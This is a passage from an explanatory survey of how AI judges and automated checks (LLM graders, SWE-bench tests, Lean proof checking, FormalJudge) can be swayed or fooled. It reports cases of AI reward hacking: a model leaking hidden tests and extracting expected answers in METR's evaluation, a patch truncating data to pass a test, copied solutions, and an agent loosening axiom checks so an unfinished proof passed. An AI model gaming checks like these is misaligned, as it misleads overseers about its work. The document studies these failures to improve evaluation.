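The migration of 200 customer records is the clearest example of over-trust. When there was no note, the judge counted 200 new rows in the customer table. It also confirmed that the new ID numbers continued from the old ones, that the fields required to be empty were empty, and that individual customers matched the task's data. It passed the run with a confidence of 0.99.

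When given a note of failure, the judge made much the same checks and got the same results. It then wrote that it needed to reconcile them with the expert's claim, so it recounted the rows and again found 200. It concluded that the database strongly indicated success, but that it would defer to the expert, who it said had independently verified failure. It marked the run as failed with a confidence of 0.7. It could not name any requirement that the agent had missed, and it listed the note among its evidence.

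In one case of hallucination, an agent had sorted nine files into folders by size, and the judge confirmed that all nine were in the right place. The judge then decided that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the real test would check a different one, even though a command the judge had run showed that the agent's folder was the one under evaluation.

In the example of under-investigation, one judge saw a false note that the agent had succeeded. The agent had to analyse a company database with about 300,000 employees, but it made up its own table of 12 people and analysed that instead. The judge without the note made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. The judge with the note made 11 calls and never queried the real tables. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own sample data, but called this a minor concern and rated the work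 95% complete.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's. Under-investigation accounted for 11% of the two judges' flips together, which leaves 14% to 22% for hallucination. The open models' failures were spread more evenly across the three modes.

These shares depend on the models that did the sorting. Three people independently labelled 97 of the flips, all on whether the agent had succeeded. By majority, they classed 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. The models' labels matched theirs 74% of the time, but the models classed 26 flips as hallucination, compared with 9 for the people. Over-trust was the most common mode in both sets of labels, so the disagreement does not affect the main finding.

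Some cases of over-trust are less clear-cut than the migration. An agent had to find East Asian string instruments in a museum's collection and called one a *huqin*. The museum calls it an *erhu*, which is a type of huqin. Without a note, the judge accepted the name in two of three attempts. With a note, it rejected the name every time. The judge was already undecided about how strict to be, and the note may have settled the question.

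### What the mitigations cost

The note always contradicted the verdict the judge gave without it, so it was true whenever that verdict was wrong. Brown and colleagues therefore also measured a helpful flip rate, the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected. They tested four mitigations on Sonnet 4.6.

The guard instruction told the judge that earlier reviews may be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. The learned skill was a page of advice based on the judge's past mistakes. The sufficiency gate was a second pass that overturned any failing verdict that did not cite a specific observed fault. The last mitigation required the judge to cite evidence for every requirement.

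To compare the mitigations, suppose the judge grades 400 runs and gets 300 right without a note, which is close to Sonnet 4.6's actual accuracy. The last column shows how many more verdicts would be correct with each mitigation than with the note and no mitigation.

| Mitigation | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Net correct verdicts gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | – |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | +21 |
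| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | +13 |
| Sufficiency gate | 16% | 29% | +5 |
| Citing evidence | 16% | 19% | −5 |

Brown and colleagues stress that the mitigations that work best against harmful flips remove even more of the helpful ones. That is true in percentage points, but the judge started with three times as many right verdicts as wrong ones, so the guard instruction is still clearly worth using. On these figures, requiring evidence is not worth it, because it prevents 6 harmful flips but also 11 helpful ones.

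Even with the guard instruction, the notes overturned 5% of correct verdicts. The instruction was also written with the knowledge that the threat was a note from an authority, so it would probably work less well against unanticipated influences. Sonnet 4.6 was the judge least affected by the notes without the instruction, and the instruction might help Opus 4.7 more or less than it helped Sonnet 4.6.

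### When a note should count as evidence

A judge that ignored every note would lose something, because a real reviewer's opinion is evidence. How much it should matter depends on how reliable the reviewer is and on how much the judge already knows. For a note of failure,

odds of failure after the note = odds of failure before × P(note | run failed) / P(note | run succeeded)

as long as the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the judge's. Suppose that reviewers are right 90% of the time, whether a run failed or succeeded. A note of failure then multiplies the odds of failure by 9. If a judge's passes are right 76% of the time, a note raises the chance of failure from 24% to about 74%, and the judge should defer.

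The migration was different because the judge had checked the rows itself. It was 99% confident of success before it read the note, so the same note should have raised the chance of failure only to about 8%. The reviewer would have to be right about 99.6% of the time to justify the judge's final 70% confidence in failure. The judge had no information about the reviewer's record, so by its own numbers it was wrong to defer. Those numbers may be unreliable, but they show why the strength of the judge's own evidence matters more than the expert's title.

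The notes in the experiment always contradicted the verdict the judge had given without a note, so they were true for only about 25% to 30% of runs, far less often than a competent reviewer's would be. With notes on every run, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy barely changed (from 74.7% to 75.1%) because the notes corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong. Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 62.3%. Because the notes were wrong so often, the results are better evidence of how readily a judge gives way than of how much harm an ordinary reviewer's comments would do.

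A note is more useful if it gives the judge something to check. Brown and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and asked it to mark which error types on a fixed list were present. When a note stated that the listed errors were present, the judge marked 46% to 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked. When the note asked it to verify them instead, the judge relied on the note much less and marked 22% to 24%. Some of the added errors may be real, because the runs had failed and the experiment had no ground truth for individual error types.

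Even a note that gives no reasons can prompt a better check. In one research task, an agent had listed a film among a director's favourites, and the page that could confirm it was blocked. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the run. Given a note that the run had failed, the judge found an archived copy of the page, saw that the film was not on the list, and failed the run. About a third of the helpful flips came from better investigation like this. In another 29%, the judge simply followed a note that happened to be right.

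A judge also has to consider where a note came from. In the same error-marking test, notes attributed to a domain expert had about twice the effect of notes attributed to another AI judge (80% against 38%). Anyone who can write to the judge's instructions can claim to be an expert, so giving these notes more weight is sensible only if the attributions are reliable. A note placed in the agent's own record had more than half the effect of the same note in the judge's instructions. An agent might therefore sway its judge by writing in its own record that someone had approved the work, although Brown and colleagues did not test that case.

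A safer arrangement would have the judge reach a verdict before it sees any note, and then check the reviewer's specific objections. If the judge and reviewer still disagree and no check settles the matter, a person could decide. None of the four mitigations works this way. This arrangement would require a second round of checking whenever there is a note, and would help only if the reviewer gives reasons.

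## What passing the SWE-bench tests shows about a code change

Brown and colleagues had to know which verdicts were correct before they could say that a false note had overturned a correct one. For software repairs, they relied on the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that developers also use to compare coding agents. These tests pass some wrong changes and fail some right ones, and any judge that runs them makes the same mistakes.

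### How the benchmark grades a change

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request that someone posted to the project, and from the pull request (a proposed change to the code) with which the developers resolved it. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It writes a patch, meaning a set of edits. The benchmark applies the patch and runs two sets of tests:

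- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the original fix. They check whether the patch breaks something that used to work.

The patch has to pass every test in both sets, and the model never sees them.

Most of these tests come from the same pull request as the fix. The developers wrote them to confirm the solution they already had, not to judge every possible solution. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, also point out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the pull request changed. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks a feature tested in another file.

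OpenAI hired 93 developers to remove unfair tasks, and in 2024 it released the 500 that remained as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor with 731 public tasks in several programming languages.

### A test that is too weak and one that is too narrow

Wang and colleagues describe a wrong patch for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that creating an ordinary point in the plane crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when automatic evaluation was off. With evaluation off, SymPy's check treated every number as imaginary. The original fix corrected the check, but an agent called CodeStory wrote a patch that skipped it whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points then worked, but SymPy also accepted points that had imaginary coordinates. The patch still passed the tests because none of them tried such a point.

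*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example of a test that is too narrow. In Django, a framework for building websites, a form field for choosing dates crashed if someone submitted a very large year, month or day. The issue's only request was to stop the crash. The test passes only if the field returns exactly the string "0-0-0", though nothing in the issue would lead a developer to that value. A patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

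### What follows from a pass

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, describe a well-formed task by three nested sets of behaviour:

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

B(T) is the behaviour the tests check, B(P) is what the task description requires, and B(G) is everything the original fix does. Passing the tests guarantees only that a patch agrees with the task on B(T). In the SymPy example, rejecting imaginary points while evaluation is off is in B(P) but not B(T), so a patch could get it wrong and still pass.

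The Django example is a counterexample to the assumption that B(T) is a subset of B(P), because returning "0-0-0" is in both B(T) and B(G) but the issue does not require it.

A pass shows only that the patched program gave the expected results on the inputs in the selected tests, in the environment where they ran. It does not show that the program is right on other inputs, which would take a proof, or that features without selected tests still work. It also does not show that the project's developers would accept the code, or that the model worked out the solution itself. A failure shows that the patch is wrong only if the tests require nothing beyond the task description.

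### Passing patches that fail stronger tests

Wang and colleagues checked 877 passing patches by three agents against all the tests that the projects' developers had written, including those in files the benchmark ignores. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. This figure is harder to dispute than others of its kind because nobody had to write a new test.

They then had a language model write tests that pass on either the patch or the original fix and fail on the other. They found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. A patch can behave differently from the original fix and still be correct, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, but the true share could be considerably higher because two thirds of the sample was undecided.

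*UTBoost* (2025) adds machine-written tests to each task and corrects errors in the program that reads the test results. Together these changes exposed 169 patches that SWE-bench Verified had wrongly passed.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to find and fill gaps in the tests. GPT-5 wrote tests for lines of code near the fix that no existing test ran. It also wrote incorrect patches that looked plausible and passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. Of 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

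One of Yu and colleagues' examples is close to the line between a fair test and a narrow one. A Django task asked for a change to how the program passes a database password to another program. The function named in the issue accepts only text, so the original fix converted the password to text first. The old test used only a text password, and 25 patches passed without the conversion. The new test uses a number. A careful developer might well have foreseen a numeric password, but the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention one.

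Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which their new tests demanded details specific to the original fix. They corrected these tests by hand. Excluding the 53 tasks instead would have left 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. Of 100 rejected patches they examined, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

TestJack, the system that Yao and colleagues built, is a tool-using judge. An AI agent breaks the task description into requirements, reads one patch, and writes tests for the requirements it suspects the patch violates. A test t counts against the patch if

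t checks a requirement of the task, t(original fix) = pass, and t(patch) = fail

Running the test on the original fix protects against a judge that misunderstands the task and expects the wrong result. Because the original fix also contains incidental choices, a second agent then rejects any test that demands something the task description does not. That decision still depends on a language model's reading of the task.

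Across SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and three newer benchmarks, TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%) by recent models. This is not an error rate for SWE-bench alone. The designers of the three newer benchmarks had tried to avoid weak tests.

| Added tests | Passing patches examined | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| All the developers' tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 7.8% |
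| New tests for each task (Yu and colleagues) | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| New tests for each patch (Yao and colleagues) | 4,487 | 34.4% |

More thorough checking probably explains some of the rise in the share of passing patches found to be wrong. The rise does not show that agents are getting worse, because the studies used different agents and partly different tasks. A patch that passes even the strongest of these tests may still be wrong, and a new test that is too narrow raises the share by rejecting correct patches.

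### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. The tests required specific implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for things the task description did not mention in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other problems.

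In one case where the tests are too narrow, they import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails at the import, before any test checks its behavior. In one case where the tests covered too much, the original pull request had fixed three issues, but the task description included only one. Models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

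The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be more common. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. Even if the 362 tasks outside this group were all sound, the share of flawed tasks would be higher than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had earlier estimated.

A model that passes a test nobody could pass by reading the issue may have seen the fix in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so all of them had seen part of the benchmark in training. OpenAI stopped reporting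 scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these tasks by running tests and reading the projects' code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers looked at each marked task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Both reviews covered only tasks the filter had marked, so they could not catch flaws that it missed.

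Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too weak rather than too strict. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the reviewing agents did so in 4.1%. Other tasks had descriptions that left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have memorized the solution or happened to make the same choice as the original developers.

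### Finding and loosening narrow tests

Expert audits are expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu tried AI judges. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read a task's description and its tests, without running anything. Each judge decided whether the tests would accept every correct patch that competent developers might write without seeing the tests or the original fix. A task counted as too narrow only if both judges decided that some correct patch would fail.

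The method did well on 206 tasks where earlier evidence gave an answer. It flagged 100 of the 112 that human auditors had found too narrow, and 4 of the 94 that annotators had approved and nearly all leading agents had solved in different ways. It flagged 23% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. With those error rates, the missed tasks and false alarms on SWE-bench Verified would almost cancel out. But the 206 tasks were fairly clear cases. The judges' agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.82 on them and only 0.61 on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, so the 23% figure is less certain than the validation suggests.

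Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the looser ones. Some of these patches are probably wrong, since a looser test can also miss mistakes. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed.

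Counting the newly passing patches as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks (6.6 to 12 percentage points) to each of the 30 leading agents. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests took away 14.6 points on average. The two corrections partly cancel in an agent's total score, so the total might be close to the truth even though many individual results are wrong. A judge that uses the tests to accept or reject one patch at a time would still make those individual errors.

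### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, can reject a working patch if its code is hard to read, breaks the project's conventions or lacks documentation. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares test results with this wider standard on 18 real tasks from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge.

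All four patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not implement the main function correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch ready, while the original developers spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. These estimates are rough, and four patches is a small sample.

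In a larger study published in March 2026, METR (2026) had four actual maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68%.

METR treats that 68% as the best score a patch writer could expect from these reviewers, and divides the models' merge rates by it. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. These two gaps imply that the maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing AI patches. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the passing AI patches, even allowing for the noise in their decisions.

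The adjustment assumes that maintainers would refuse good AI patches as often as they refused good human ones. Some maintainers may have recognised the human fixes, which were already in their projects, and this would have made the models look worse by comparison. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

Maintainers could give one of three main reasons for refusing a patch: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. Stronger tests might catch the first two. Quality was a large part of the difference between models. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in quality. Many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more that passed without solving the problem.

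METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. In a small check, maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only 1 of 27 issues. Results from OpenAI and from Aggarwal and Hu suggest that the tests reject valid patches more often than that. If so, the overall gap between test scores and merge rates would be smaller. The estimate that maintainers accepted about 40% of passing patches would hardly change, because it covers only patches that passed.

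These results don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. Maintainers also turned down 32% of the human fixes, which suggests that a refusal could be a matter of taste.

### A pass that the model did not earn

Even good tests can't show how a model arrived at a solution. In METR's 2025 study, agents sometimes found the original fix on the internet, and METR excluded those attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes. A copied solution may be correct, in which case a stronger test would not reveal the copying.

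Models also exploit the tests. Yao and colleagues describe a task in which a test compared the lengths of two compressed files. One model's code cut the end off the compressed data to make it shorter. The patch passed, although nobody could have decompressed the result. The test would have caught this if it had opened the file.

In June 2026, METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much such passes can matter (METR, 2026). The evaluation used METR's own software tasks, not SWE-bench. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task, it hid code in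 its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

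The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although every row uses the same attempts by the model. Each way of scoring cheating has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several long tasks, which the estimate depends on most, and produced an interval whose upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would still count as success under all three methods.

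METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also notes that how often a model cheats can depend on its instructions as well as on the model itself. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, METR thought GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models.

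## Proof checkers and the gap between what is proved and what was meant

Most of the cases below use Lean, a type of formal checker called a proof assistant. An AI judge that relies on Lean depends on the translation from ordinary language into a formal statement, but not on web pages or somebody's choice of test inputs.

### What Lean's acceptance guarantees

A formal result consists of a statement, which contains the definitions, assumptions and conclusion, and a proof, which derives the conclusion from the assumptions. Authors seldom write out every inference. Instead, they call tactics, small programs that look for the next steps, and Lean assembles the result into a proof term, a complete record of the reasoning. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows Lean's rules.

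The kernel checks the finished record, so it does not matter who or what produced the record. A language model can guess and a tactic can have a bug, but the kernel rejects any proof that contains a wrong step. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no person reviews any of the proofs.

The guarantee holds only if the proof is complete. An author can write "sorry" where a proof is missing, or add an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. Careful projects therefore have Lean list the axioms behind each theorem and allow only three standard ones. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents formalised a result from quantum computing. One agent loosened the list of permitted axioms, which let an unfinished proof through, and an audit caught the change fourteen minutes later.

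Listing the axioms does not catch an unproved step that an author has made an assumption in the theorem's statement. If the hard step P is missing from a proof of Q, the author can prove "if P, then Q" instead, and P will not appear in the list of axioms. Someone has to compare the statement with the original claim to notice this.

### How one swapped phrase empties a theorem

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses a standard theorem as its example: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its end points, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1.) For a function f on a set K, the conclusion is

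∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

or in words, there is a point x in K whose value is at least as large as the value at every y in K. Suppose that the translator swaps the two phrases:

∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

In the swapped version, x may be different for each y, so choosing x = y always works, because f(y) ≤ f(y). This proof takes one line and uses neither continuity nor compactness. The function f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies the swapped version even though it has no maximum.

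The mistake is harder to see inside a definition. Suppose a file defines "attains its maximum" with the quantifiers swapped and then states that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. The theorem looks correct, and Lean accepts its proof. A reader would have to look up the definition to see that the theorem is trivial.

A definition can also make a theorem apply to nothing. If the file's definition of "compact" accidentally required a set both to have a largest element and to have none, no set would be compact, and Lean would accept any conclusion about compact sets. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes tools that look for theorems of this kind in tests for theorem-proving programs, but detecting many of the defects it discusses requires understanding that those tools lack.

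A translation can also fail in the opposite direction. The theorem in ordinary language leaves out the condition that K is nonempty, because mathematicians take it for granted. A literal translation would be false, since the empty set contains no x, and a judge that used it could reject a correct answer because the formal version has no proof.

Reading the statements is much less work than reading the proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examined ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. Checking that the formal statements match the claims requires reading only 0.263% of the Lean text, or about 57 kilobytes. But the 38 theorem statements rely on 218 definitions written for the release, and the reader must compare each with its usual meaning. If each definition had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake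 would be 89%. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert in the subject had checked this part of the text, although OpenAI accepts responsibility for the correctness of the proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

### How often automatic translations are faithful

Translation by hand is slow, so researchers have language models do it, a task they call autoformalization. The easiest measure of success is the compile rate, the share of translations that Lean accepts as well formed. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) explains that this measure gives false passes because a translation can compile but state a different theorem. Another check is to have Lean prove that a translation is equivalent to a reference version. This gives false fails, because a correct translation can differ too much from the reference for the proof to succeed. Mathematicians who know Lean are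 reliable judges, but they cannot read every translation in a large test.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how much the compile rate overstates success on 227 university-level statements. It accepted a translation only if it compiled and two AI judges from different model families both found it faithful. On a random sample, this criterion agreed with the majority of human graders in 91.5% of cases, and its errors were mostly rejections of faithful translations. An agent with tools produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but translations that met the criterion for only 57.7%. The criterion therefore rejected about a third of the translations that compiled, though some of these were probably faithful.

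Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in compile rate, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the faithfulness criterion. The messages help a model write a well-formed statement but contain no information about what the user meant.

Newer models translate much better. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single-attempt translations. These figures are not directly comparable with the 57.7%, because acceptance by one judge is a looser standard than acceptance by both. In a pilot test on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of an automatic translator's output did not keep the original meaning.

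An average error rate can hide the cases that matter most to a judge. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts found unfaithful handling in 18 of 1,038 correct steps but in 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes did not fit. Lean could not compile a statement containing the mistake, so the translator kept revising until it had fixed it, despite an instruction to preserve it. A judge that graded the repaired version would accept the incorrect step.

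Some systems check the translation before accepting the proof. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a language model score each formal statement on several points, such as whether it involves the same objects as the original and whether the implication runs the right way. A statement that fails a critical point, for example by stating the converse, counts as unfaithful even if its average score is high. The scores still depend on the model's reading of the original and the formal statement.

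### When the theorem is true and the written proof is wrong

Proving a theorem in Lean shows that the theorem is true, but not that a particular written proof of it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this with a simple polynomial in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

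Lean can accept a model's translation of a flawed written proof because the model typically revises the translation until it passes, using the written proof only as a guide. Lean checks whether the final version proves the theorem, and it has no access to the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the model can produce a proof that Lean accepts only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much larger proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to the announcement, a solution can blow up, meaning it stops being well behaved after a finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4, but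 the corresponding Lean result is weaker because it needs derivatives up to order m + 5. The Lean proof also proves a different bound on a pressure term, using a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The argument in OpenAI's paper therefore still needs a referee, even if the theorem is settled.

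*KAPPA* (2026) describes a judge that checks a paper's argument by translating it into Lean. It uses separate review steps to check whether the formal statements match the text. On four statistics papers with answer keys written in advance, 17 of its 19 verdicts matched the key or an outcome the key allowed. It also found the published errors in three papers when given them without their corrections. The same language model, working as a single agent with Lean, found those errors too, but it missed problems in the longest paper and reported some results as proved when it had proved only narrower versions. With seven papers, each checked once, the test is too small to give an error rate.

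### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.

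For those results, a successful check means the formal statement follows from its definitions, its assumptions and the axioms, which rules out a sign error or a missing case in the Lean proof. Mathematicians still have to decide whether the formal statement matches the headline claim, whether the manuscript's argument is correct, and whether the result is as new or important as OpenAI suggests.

OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that results without Lean proofs might contain errors. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

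On October 7, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting proofs, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems.

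Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but that does not give an error rate, because nobody has checked the rest with equal care. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. But he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he is concerned about the more than half of the manuscripts that lack Lean proofs.

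Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he read cited other people's work better. In late November, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, had simplified his own work. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, nobody had yet verified that proof, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it.

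The Lean proofs are not much easier to learn from. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 Lean projects from OpenAI's library with mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Intermediate claims normally save work because a proof can establish something once and reuse it, but they made the proof longer in 40% of OpenAI's proofs, against 13% in mathlib. The kernel does not prevent this, since it accepts any valid proof, however clumsy. The comparison does not control for subject matter.

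### How FormalJudge checks an agent's actions

Formal checking can also apply to ordinary tasks if somebody translates their requirements into logic. In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built a judge that does this for the records of AI agents. In the paper's example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on an $800 budget and adds that, if the trip involves flying, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay that starts on March 15.

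FormalJudge works in four phases.

1. A language model splits the request into small questions, such as what the bookings cost in total and when the flight arrives.
2. An ordinary program reads the answers that appear as structured data, and a language model finds the others in the agent's record.
3. A language model writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. Here they are: total ≤ budget, and if there is a flight, check-in ≥ arrival.
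4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, decides whether all the requirements hold.

The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel starts a day before the traveller arrives, so FormalJudge rejects the bookings.

The example also contains an unfaithful translation. The user asked for a hotel booking that starts on the day of arrival, but the formula only requires it to start on or after that day. A booking from March 18 would satisfy the formula and leave the traveller without a room for two nights. Z3 would still confirm that every requirement held, because it checks only the formula.

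Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with other judges on the records of seven agents. Every judge used Claude Opus 4.5 as its language model. The three tests cover unsafe actions (Agent-SafetyBench), tasks such as ordering food and booking travel (VitaBench), and agents that fake results instead of admitting failure (Deceivers). The table gives accuracy, averaged here over the seven agents.

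| Judge | Agent-SafetyBench | VitaBench | Deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| Unaided, with the record organised into fields | 65.3% | 67.3% | 73.9% |
| With Python | 66.4% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| FormalJudge | 76.2% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge scored highest for every agent on every test. It beat the judge with Python by about 10, 5 and 19 points on the three tests, and the unaided judge by more.

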